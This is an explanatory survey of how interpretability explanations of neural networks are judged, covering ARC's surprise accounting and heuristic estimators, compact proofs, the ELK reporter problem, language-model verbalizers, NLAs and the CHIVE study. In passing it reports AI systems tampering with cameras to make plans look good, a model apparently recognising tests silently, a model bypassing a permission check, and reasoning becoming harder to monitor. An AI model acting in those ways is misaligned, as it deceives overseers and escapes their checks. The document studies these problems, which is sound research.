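1. The final gate is an OR. It might have been an AND, so this fact costs 1 bit. An OR gate gives TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, which lowers the surprise of each TRUE to 0.415 bits.
2. The NOT gates follow a pattern. Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the eight pairs of wires that carry the circuit's inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In the other seven pairs, both wires have one or neither does. These 15 facts cost 15 bits.
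3. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This costs 7 bits, one for each pair of gates.

The second step helps because every input now reaches the two halves with opposite values. If an AND gate in one half faces an OR gate in the other, opposite inputs always produce opposite outputs. If the two gates are of the same type, their outputs differ only half the time. An investigator who has not noticed the third fact must allow for both cases, so the chance that counterparts differ falls from 100% at the circuit's inputs to 75%, then 62.5%, then 56.25% for the two values entering the final OR gate. That gate outputs FALSE only when both values are FALSE, which now has a probability of 21.875%. An investigator who knows the third fact can conclude that the two halves always disagree, so the final gate cannot output FALSE.

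| Facts stated | Bits in the explanation | Chance of TRUE | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 75% | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the NOT gates | 16 | 78.125% | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the AND and OR gates | 23 | 100% | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and removes 15.08. An investigator who added one pattern at a time and required each to bring a clear improvement would stop at about 107 bits, although they could explain everything with another 7 bits.

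Hilton knows that 23 bits is about as low as the total can go, because he built the circuit. He chose the top half at random, copied it in negated form, and joined the halves with an OR gate. A random circuit of this shape would have the same structure with probability 2^−23, so the total matches the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. He suggests making the same comparison in general to check whether a better explanation is likely to exist.

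This explanation is also a proof, but a good explanation doesn't have to be one. If a circuit computes a cryptographic hash function, the best available explanation may treat its output as random. A lookup table can also be an acceptable explanation of a network that memorises facts, if no other explanation has a lower total.

### What the circuit might have been

The OR gate takes 1 bit to specify only if the alternatives were AND and OR. Hilton's count depends on a reference class, the set of circuits that the investigator treats as having been possible, with a probability for each. In his reference class, every gate is equally likely to be AND or OR, and every wire into a gate has a 50% chance of having a NOT gate.

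The total depends on the class of circuits. If XOR gates were also allowed and equally likely, each of the eight facts about gates would take 1.58 bits, and the full explanation would take 27.7 bits. If the class contained only circuits whose bottom half negates the top half, the only fact left to state would be that the final gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit.

Hilton acknowledges that the choice of reference class is somewhat arbitrary, and that ARC has not resolved this obstacle to formalizing surprise accounting. ARC wants to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, and perhaps some that match no precise probability distribution. This makes choosing a reference class harder than choosing a prior for a probe, because the prior only has to cover the weights of one architecture, while a reference class has to cover anything about a network that an explanation might point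 out.

Surprise accounting also has a different purpose from minimum description length, the principle of choosing the model that gives the shortest total code for a dataset. Surprise accounting takes the model as given and is used to find the explanation of its behavior that needs the fewest bits. If the dataset is the 256 inputs to Hilton's circuit, each with the output TRUE, minimum description length selects a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. This simpler circuit summarizes the data well, but it does not explain why Hilton's circuit outputs TRUE for every input.

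In practice, an investigator would not know in advance that a network always behaves well, so Hilton suggests starting from a behaviour seen in samples, such as an output that is TRUE at least 99% of the time. The 23-bit explanation is probably still the best one for that weaker claim, and it also shows that the output is always TRUE. This could help with safety if a short explanation of ordinary behaviour also shows what the network does on inputs nobody has tried.

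### From bits to errors at ARC

ARC has since moved to a different standard. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the aim is to estimate a network's average output from its weights and an explanation, at least as accurately as by running the network on random inputs. The requirements are roughly:

```
length of explanation  ≤  constant × size of the network
running time           ≤  constant × (1/ε²) × time for one run
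average squared error  ≤  ε² × average variance of the output
```

The last two lines match what an investigator gets from 1/ε² random samples. The first line allows the explanation to be about as long as the network and as hard for a person to read, since an algorithm will use it. ARC now limits the explanation's length instead of adding it to the error.

The first version of this standard had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the average output. The alignment map in the four-input example had much the same flaw. ARC addresses this by asking for the average on a randomly chosen question about the network, so an explanation has to help with more questions than it could list.

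The estimate must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, and a crude first argument gives an average output of 0. An investigator checks 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average, but a mechanistic estimate would be 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because she has no structural reason to think that the other inputs are similar and would need an explanation to reach 1.

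The main result so far concerns networks that need none. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study simple layered networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. They calculate the average and spread of the values at each layer, along with higher-order corrections called cumulants, and pass these forward to the next layer. For a single neuron that replaces negative inputs with zero, a formula gives the average output as 0.399, while the average of 100 samples would typically be wrong by about 0.06.

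For a network with n neurons per layer, they prove that this approach can be n times faster than sampling at the same error. The proof covers a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and sufficiently small errors. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the approach beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events whose probability it estimated became rarer, which matters if the event is a catastrophic failure.

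Random weights contain no learned structure, so this result does not test whether a trained network has a short explanation. AIcrowd and ARC are running a contest to improve the estimators, and ARC has promised at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd says the estimators break down as networks get deeper, and it calls the same task for trained networks "remarkably hard".

Earlier work on trained language models had mixed results. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, used simplified estimators of this kind to find the probability of outputs too rare to appear in ordinary samples. They clearly beat plain sampling but did worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for having done so.

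Counting bits may become relevant again once ARC has to describe learned structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, suggests that certain types of compression are the best way to communicate structure. One candidate is a series of programs that could each have produced the network, with longer programs taking less time to run. He admits that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case.

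In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, describes ARC's programme as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding such an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, for instance by training the network, and he gives this less than a 50% chance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If ARC fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that this will be clear within 6 to 12 months.

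### Proofs that a network finds the largest number

ARC's estimates come without guarantees. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead turns an explanation into a proof of a lower bound on a network's accuracy. A better explanation should give a shorter proof, a higher bound, or both.

They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers differed only in their random seeds and were right 99.92% of the time on average. They give more weight to larger numbers and copy the number with the most weight. Before normalisation, increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4.

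Every proof consists of a mathematical argument that a certain program never overstates the accuracy of any network with this architecture, and a record of running that program on one network's weights. The record is far longer, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. They wrote 102 versions of the program, which they call proof strategies, and tried them on all 151 networks. They also checked the approach on 604 more networks that choose from lists of other lengths.

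| Proof strategy | Operations | Average accuracy bound | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% | 8,000 |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | 2 million | 28.3% | 8,000 |

The last column counts the free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's structural assumptions are right. Gross and colleagues use it to measure how much the explanation leaves out.

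The first proof runs the network on all 16.8 million lists and requires no understanding of how it works. The cubic proof uses the fact that the output depends on a weighted average. To cover the list (3, 17, 42, 9), for example, it checks lists that keep the largest number, 42, and the last number, 9, and fill the other places with copies of one number from the list, such as (3, 3, 42, 9) and (17, 17, 42, 9). If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original list, which is a mixture of them. The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its bound is less than five points lower.

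Shorter proofs group many of these cases together and assume the worst about each group. A detailed explanation can greatly improve the bounds they give. Suppose one part of the network contributes either 0 or 10 to a score, and a second part contributes 10 when the first contributes 0 and 0 when the first contributes 10, give or take 1. The total is never below 9, but a proof that takes the worst value of each part separately gives a lower bound of −1. If the proof first moves the predictable portion of the second part into the first, the first part is always 10 and the remainder is at least −1, so the bound is 9. The same step raised the average bound of the sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations.

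The bottom three proofs in the table are also about the same length, although their bounds differ greatly. The strategies lower in the table are meant to scale better to networks with larger vocabularies, but at this size they lose accuracy and make the proof almost no shorter.

It is harder for a false explanation to pass here than with an alignment map. The proof has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out takes its worst possible value, so an explanation that misses what the network relies on leads to a weak bound. A proof based on the carry plane in Llama would presumably give a weak bound, since Llama adds almost as well without that plane. Gross and colleagues found some direct support for a link between tighter bounds and faithfulness. Several of their proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound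 was tighter for networks in which this was closer to the truth.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to judge mechanistic explanations, regardless of how researchers found them, and holds that a useful bound generally requires such an explanation. The second claim is plausible for short proofs, but the brute-force proof gives a perfect bound without a mechanistic explanation. We can therefore judge understanding from the bound only if we also consider the proof's length.

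### Small errors that add up

The worst-case assumption is also the method's main weakness. If an explanation leaves out 1,000 small effects, each adding or subtracting 1, a proof must allow for a total error of 1,000. If their signs are unrelated, the total is usually around 32.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in the attention calculation, which multiplies several matrices together. A simple approximation of the product has only a small error. Approximating each matrix separately and never computing the product would take less compute, but the proof then has to allow for the separate errors combining in the worst way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up, in which case a better explanation would not help.

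This happened in a network with one layer and no neurons outside its attention head. ARC concludes that proofs are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks, because a proof must account for every way the parts could interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour. In its heuristic explanations, ARC assumes that parts are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. Mathematicians reason similarly when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, which nobody has proved.

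ARC applied this approach to one of the networks that pick the largest number. The argument roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the leftover errors instead of bounding them, and its result is much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs' results are. However, it doesn't protect against false explanations as the proofs do. If the leftover parts worked together in a way nobody had noticed, the estimate could be wrong, while the proof would still hold.

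### Simplicity under a fixed limit on error

Compact proofs produce a curve of length against tightness, while surprise accounting adds the corresponding quantities together. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue instead that an investigator should decide how much error an explanation may have, then look for the simplest explanation within that limit.

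Adding the two terms can favour a different explanation than limiting the correction does. Say explanation A takes 500 bits to state and 100 to correct, while explanation B takes 300 to state and 250 to correct. B has the lower total, at 550 bits against 600. But if the investigator allows at most 150 bits of correction, only A qualifies.

Ordinary model selection adds the terms because the data are noisy. Nobody knows how much of the remaining error a better model could remove, so investigators need the sum to decide when further complexity would only fit noise. With a trained network, however, the investigator has the exact weights and can compute what the network does on any input. Any mismatch is therefore a fault in the explanation, and she can measure it and set a limit. Setting a limit on error in predicting labels would be risky because it might be one that no probe can reach, as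 Whitney and colleagues found with their tolerance.

Even an investigator who knows the network exactly has to choose which inputs matter. Gauderis and colleagues let the investigator measure error on natural inputs, on inputs relevant to one task, or under interventions, and an explanation can be within the error limit for one choice but not another. They also require the explanation to be accurate enough to reconstruct every component it describes, so one that only reproduces the network's final output would not qualify.

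Their measure of complexity, compositional description length, has an objective and a subjective part:

```
L = L(wiring) + Σ L(component)        objective
  + L(interpreting the components)    subjective
```

The objective part is the number of bits needed to state how the network divides into components, how they connect, and what each one computes. The subjective part is the number needed to relate those components to concepts that a particular person understands. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the sum of the two parts is at least the length of the explanation's shortest description, so reducing the sum lowers an upper bound on that length.

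They calculate the objective part for a small classifier that takes 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. Each parameter adds 8 bits, and each component or connection adds 16.

| Description of the classifier | Components and connections | Parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large matrix | 3 | 256 | 48 + 2,048 = 2,096 bits |
| Separate outputs, with colour also reading the animal pathway | 10 | 208 | 160 + 1,664 = 1,824 bits |
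| Fully separate animal and colour pathways | 9 | 200 | 144 + 1,600 = 1,744 bits |

The last description is possible because the classifier doesn't use the animal pathway to judge colour. Removing the unused connection saves 16 bits for the wiring and 64 bits for eight parameters.

Gauderis and colleagues write that the constants matter less than the direction of the change. This holds for the last step, which removes a connection and some parameters and so saves bits whatever the constants are, but not for the comparison with the single matrix. If each component or connection took 80 bits, the matrix would take 2,288 bits and the separate pathways 2,320, so leaving the network as one block would give the shorter description. This is the problem of reference classes again, although the investigator can at least see which conclusions depend on the constants.

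The paper offers no direct way to measure the subjective part. A shorter description can be harder to understand, for example if it replaces components that relate linearly to familiar concepts with others that do not. Simplifying the network helps only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to the interpretation. Gauderis and colleagues propose choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to forms that people tend to find easier, such as sparse ones. If the code orders descriptions by how hard they actually are to interpret, any compression is guaranteed to improve the total. The theorem assumes this ordering, but whether a given code has it depends on what people find easy to interpret.

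### Dictionaries of features and pieces of weights

Researchers have used description length to choose the components themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers usually train it to be accurate and to use few features at a time, which favours very large dictionaries with a separate feature for every special case. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, instead count the bits needed to communicate the hidden states.

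Naming one feature takes 10 bits with a dictionary of 1,024 features and 20 bits with a dictionary of about a million. If cutting the number of active features from 20 to 10 requires the larger dictionary, naming them all still takes about 200 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues applied their measure to images of handwritten digits and found that features for line segments gave shorter descriptions than features for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments.

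Parameter decomposition divides up the network's weights instead of its hidden states. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for components that are individually simple and add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any input. Requiring the components to add up to the weights leaves less freedom to invent a mechanism than an alignment map does. The method recovered the known mechanisms of small networks, including one that represented more features than it had dimensions. It needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings, and a successor by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, extended it only to slightly larger networks.

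## Explainers that answer in plain language

Even a short technical description of a network can be hard to read, so some researchers want an explainer that answers questions in ordinary language. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, call such an explainer a reporter. It reads another network's hidden states and answers questions about what that network has computed. The alignment maps that fitted false hypotheses earlier were usually more complicated than those that fitted true ones, so a complexity penalty could at least favour true hypotheses, but with a reporter the same penalty can favour the wrong explainer.

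### Two reporters with the same answers

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans may look good only because they tamper with the camera. But if the predictor models the tampering, its hidden states should contain some record of it, which a reporter could use to report whether the diamond is still there.

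The investigator can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer, and two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those. A direct translator finds the predictor's record of the diamond and puts it into words. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each position in space, the translator finds the position that holds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the building. A human simulator takes only the footage and the plan from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

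If a thief puts a convincing picture in front of the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. Mistakes in the training labels favor the simulator, because it reproduces them and so fits the labels better than the translator does.

Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would separate the two reporters. They rejected a proposal if they could construct a plausible case in which it would fail, however unlikely that case was. Their counterexamples therefore show that a penalty isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would usually fail.

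### When the translator is the more complex reporter

A complexity penalty seems at first to favor the translator over the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, including how their concepts relate to one another, whereas the translator only has to specify where the predictor stores each concept.

However, the size of the simulator depends only on the human model, while the size of the translator depends on the predictor. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents solid objects, the translation is short. It gets longer if the predictor represents molecules, and longer still if it represents atoms or fields. With some invented figures, in which the translator needs one bit for every 100 variables in the predictor, the comparison looks like this:

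| Variables in the predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100,000 bits | 1 million bits |
| 100 million | 1 million bits | 1 million bits |
| 1 billion | 10 million bits | 1 million bits |

Beyond 100 million variables, the penalty selects the human simulator. Training a separate reporter for each kind of question only delays this, since even one concept can take arbitrarily long to translate. Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics example is not very realistic and could not grow forever, because the physical world has finite complexity, but they think translation could already be quite complex for existing networks.

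### Penalties on time and on versatility

A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness. The simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even a simple question, while the translator can look the answer up. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, looking up an answer could mean reading many of them.

The translator has an advantage here that it lacks under a complexity penalty, because it can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. The simulator has to do its own reasoning, which would take prohibitively long for some problems, such as working out what an encrypted message says. Christiano and colleagues reply that the training questions may never require such hard reasoning, and that the translator might also fail on an encrypted message. They consider this counterexample weaker than the previous one, and leave open whether a carefully chosen set of questions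 could make translation faster than simulation.

They also considered penalizing a reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it has to wait for. The translator can answer once the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, but the simulator has to wait to learn whether the camera will show any sign of it. The penalty fails if the thief disables the camera first and decides later whether to steal. The predictor can then work out what people will believe before it works out what will happen, so a reporter that answers as soon as it has either result will sometimes answer sooner than the translator but incorrectly.

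Another proposal penalizes reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might test whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which is meaningless in a predictor that stores information elsewhere. But a human simulator works with any predictor that represents the footage in the same way. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with, so it resembles the Occam effect.

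A human simulator can avoid this penalty if it first checks which predictor it is reading and gives nonsense answers for all but one. The check adds little to the reporter's complexity if the predictor has a short description, and even an enormous predictor can have one. For example, a simulation of atoms can be described briefly because every atom follows the same laws.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited further proposals the next January and February, received 197, and paid out $274,000. Two entrants suggested penalizing a reporter if a small change would make it work with many predictors, since deleting the check is a small change. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to this too. A program can be scrambled so thoroughly that adapting it is as hard as writing a new one, and a scrambled human simulator could still be simpler than a translator.

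Other entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it, so that it keeps the answers to questions but loses the details needed to guess what people will believe. But the shortest such description may come from a human simulator, which would work out what a person would believe and store only that, leaving out everything in the predictor that means nothing to people. The Alignment Research Center is unsure whether a simulator could do this with a feasible amount of computation, and counts the proposal as a real obstacle for a bad reporter.

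The most promising idea may be to compare answers across cases. If two plans are nearly identical and the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is probably a human simulator. A bad reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent, but this might take more computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues say their argument against the idea is far from conclusive. At the time, Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that some method works in every case.

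### Training a language model to describe hidden states

Researchers now build plain-language explainers from language models. The target is the model under study, and the verbalizer is the model that describes the target's hidden states. An eight-billion-parameter verbalizer has nearly 1,000 times as many parameters as a rotation of Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state, and it also contains extensive knowledge of the world.

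Patchscopes, an early method, usually needs no training. The investigator takes a hidden state from the target and inserts it into a copy of the same model while the copy processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The copy's continuation is the description. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) instead fine-tunes the verbalizer on a dataset called LatentQA, which pairs hidden states with questions and correct answers. Activation oracles extend this training to classifying hidden states and predicting the surrounding text, according to *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026).

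Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need a correct answer for each hidden state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target together:

```
hidden state → verbalizer → text → reconstructor → estimated hidden state
```

Both copies first learn from descriptions written by another model. Reinforcement learning then rewards them when the estimated hidden state is close to the original. The reward does not explicitly favour faithful or even readable text, but on several measures the descriptions became more informative during training. Anthropic used NLAs to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found signs that it sometimes took a situation to be a test without stating this in its output.

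In principle, a verbalizer could also earn this reward by repeating the target's input. The reconstructor started as a copy of the target, so it could compute the hidden state from that input much as the target did. An accurate reconstruction therefore shows that the verbalizer's text contains enough information to recover the state, but the text need not state anything the target computed from its input.

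### Facts that only one model knows

A verbalizer's answer can come from the target's computation, the input, or the verbalizer's own stored knowledge. For example, if a verbalizer is given a hidden state produced by the words "United States" and answers that the currency is the dollar, the hidden state may encode only the country, and the currency may come from the verbalizer.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this with six kinds of factual question from earlier evaluations of verbalizers, including questions about a country's currency, an athlete's sport and a star's constellation. For comparison, they gave the same model the input text and the question, with no hidden states. The table shows average accuracy.

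| Model | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Overall, LIT's access to hidden states gave it no advantage over the text-only comparison, though results varied by kind of question. With Llama, for example, LIT scored higher on athletes' positions (0.66 against 0.59) but lower on the country a food comes from (0.45 against 0.58).

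Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to recover the input text from Llama's hidden states. When an ordinary Llama answered the questions from this imperfect copy, its average accuracy was again about 0.64. The hidden states contain enough of the input to explain LIT's score, though this doesn't prove that LIT works by recovering the text.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues made up people with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned the target on biographies of them. In one version, the attributes matched what the names suggest. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, but the text-only comparison, which had not been trained on the biographies, was right 36% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes so that names gave no clue, LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. In a third version, both the names and the attributes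 were invented words. The target had learned these facts, but LIT and Patchscopes got none of them right.

They also tested the reverse case, in which the verbalizer had learned the invented facts and the target had not. A faithful verbalizer should score zero here, since the target never learned the facts. LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45 on the six attributes, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. The verbalizer had learned at most ten possible answers for each attribute, so lucky guesses may account for part of these scores, but even those guesses must have come from the verbalizer.

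This is strong evidence that a verbalizer's descriptions of a target model can come from the verbalizer's own knowledge instead of the target's. However, it covers only models of about eight billion parameters and two methods that predate activation oracles and NLAs.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Another limitation of factual questions is that investigators usually want to know why a model behaved as it did. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested newer tools on such "why" questions, using a procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

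In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down, and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The names `max` and `min` had apparently misled it, since it made such mistakes in only 1 of 30 responses when the parameters were called `a` and `b`.

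CHIVE finds and tests such cases automatically:

1. It collects 30 responses from the target to each prompt. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses, and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it.
3. Opus edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways to find the cause. After each edit, CHIVE collects 30 new responses, and a second model uses the question from step 2 to count how many show the behaviour.
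4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and CHIVE discards the weaker investigations.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits, because many of the resulting explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item describes one edit, and the question is whether it would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The measured change was at least 50 points for the true items and at most 15 for the false ones. The false items aren't easy to rule out, because Opus had chosen each of those edits as worth trying.

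They removed items with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and effects that did not replicate. This left 1,294 items for Gemma and 1,497 for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted the answers. In the baseline condition, it saw only the transcript and the item. In the others, it could also make up to five calls to one tool that reads the target's hidden states:

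| Tool | What one call returns |
|---|---|
| Activation oracle | An answer to any question about a chosen stretch of the transcript |
| NLA | A description of the hidden state at up to 32 positions |
| Sparse autoencoder | The 15 most active features at up to 32 positions, each with a short description |

None of the tools improved on the baseline for either target. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, when the target was a reasoning model, and when the researchers put the discarded items back. They also saw no improvement when they varied the number of calls and positions, rewrote the prompts by hand, or had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight.

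The researchers had no obvious reason to want this result. Karvonen was first author on the paper that introduced activation oracles, and the other three co-wrote the paper on NLAs.

### Descriptions without causes

Opus 4.8 made some use of the tools. In the `randomNum` case, the NLA's description mentioned a random integer "between min and max", which helped Opus predict that new names would prevent the error. But in other cases the descriptions left out important information or were misleading, which cancelled the gains.

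The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself. Opus could usually find both in the transcript already, but it still needed the causal link between them. A model that checked the NLA's descriptions found an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the true items.

The same kinds of tool had done well in auditing games, in which an investigator looks for a behaviour that researchers have trained into a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with an NLA beat other agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools did better in these games because the cause is easier to spot. If a model has been trained to keep a word secret, an investigator can look for a concept that is active in the hidden states but absent from the conversation. When a model misreads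 `max` and `min`, the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, so it looks no different from the rest.

The study gives several possible reasons for the missing link but doesn't settle which is right. The hidden states may not contain it, in which case an explainer would need the weights or a circuit. They may contain it in a form that current tools don't put into words, or the predictor may need a better way of using the tools.

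It also excluded interchange interventions and other changes to the hidden states, because these come close to running the experiment whose outcome the predictor is supposed to predict. The result therefore doesn't apply to alignment maps.

### The text-only baseline as a charge

Both studies judge an explainer by what it adds to the text:

```
uplift = score with the explainer − score from the text alone
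```

This approach discounts an explainer's expressiveness without measuring it, so nobody has to choose a code for the verbalizer's eight billion parameters or a prior over them. LIT's 0.64 on Llama then counts as zero, and its 0.61 on Ministral as −0.07. An untrained network shows how well a map can do without anything the network has learned. The text-only baseline goes further and removes the hidden states altogether, which shows how well a reader can do without them.

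The investigator must choose the reader. If the reader has less general knowledge than the explainer, the explainer's extra knowledge will count as uplift. Suppose a weak reader scores 60% from the text and 70% with a verbalizer, while a strong reader scores 70% either way. The weak reader's ten-point gain may come from general knowledge that the strong reader already had. Opus 4.8 is a suitable reader in this respect because it is far more capable than Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B.

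In a further experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour in open-ended answers, then gave these explanations to other models that had to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak models but misled strong ones, because they often included confident, specific predictions that were wrong.

The researchers had more success training models to answer yes or no about whether an edit would change their own behaviour. On new cases, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUC of Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcript. To check whether a model has special access to its own workings, they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the improvement seems to come from the training data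 rather than from special access.

A description can be true and still provide zero uplift. For example, an NLA could correctly report that Gemma was relying on the names `max` and `min`, but this wouldn't help a reader who had already guessed it. It is also unclear how much uplift was possible, since the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

Supporters of these tools often value them for suggesting hypotheses to check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues tested this claim too with a text-only baseline, using four cases from the NLA paper. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the NLA helped trace this to training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The researchers described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked for five guesses. The cause was among the first three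 guesses in 74 of 80 attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier, but the tool's hypotheses were evidently not hard to reach without it.

### System cards and monitors

Anthropic uses these tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models, where there is usually no known answer to check their output against. In a blog post of the same name, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) discuss a claim that a model viewed its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. The claim is worded as a description of the model's state, but it reassures a reader only if the model would not have bypassed the check if it had not viewed this as legitimate. CHIVE tests predictions of that kind. They add that most case studies in system cards don't report what someone could have concluded from the transcript alone.

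Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on the tools as only "suggestive evidence", though they give two reasons why the tools may do better in system cards than in their test. Most of the behaviours that CHIVE finds are simple, such as a coding mistake, and a model may represent something like deceiving a grader more clearly internally. Investigators can also concentrate on cases where a tool's output is unusually specific.

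Transcripts may become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A tool could then add more to what a reader learns from the transcript, so the uplift could be higher for these models than for Gemma and Qwen3-8B, though someone would have to measure it.

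This concern is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate hidden states into text. Such a monitor can flag suspicious activity for further checks without identifying a cause, but to be useful it has to catch cases that a monitor reading the transcript would miss. According to Lindsey, the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

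## Whether the four charges agree

Description length, Bayesian evidence, accuracy-complexity curves and held-out tests all make it harder for a flexible map to pass as evidence for a hypothesis. But they measure different things and leave different choices to the investigator. The table lists one fault each can expose and one it can miss.

| Charge | What it measures | What the investigator chooses | A fault it can expose | A fault it can miss |
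|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | Bits needed to state the map and correct its errors | Code or prior, learning algorithm, amount of data | Memorised word tags in the part-of-speech probes | The carry map in Llama, if its extra cost is only a 2×2 matrix |
| Bayesian evidence | Probability of the data, averaged over a family of maps | Prior, approximation, amount of data | A lookup table that could have fitted any labels | A property that no later layer uses, as with fastText in the 28 labelling tasks |
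| Accuracy-complexity curve | Best accuracy at each level of complexity | Measure of complexity, its limit and its scale | A match that takes a large map on an untrained Pythia model and only a rotation on a trained one | The carry map, which gains a lot of accuracy for little complexity |
| Held-out test | Accuracy on data not used for fitting | Which examples, words or tasks are new | Memorised names in the untrained Pythia model | Maps that learn the task themselves, as on untrained equality networks |

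Some of these charges are closely related. The negative log evidence is a codelength, and the online code adds up the results of a series of held-out tests. With suitable data, all four count against a map that has merely memorised its answers, but none of them reliably detects the carry map.

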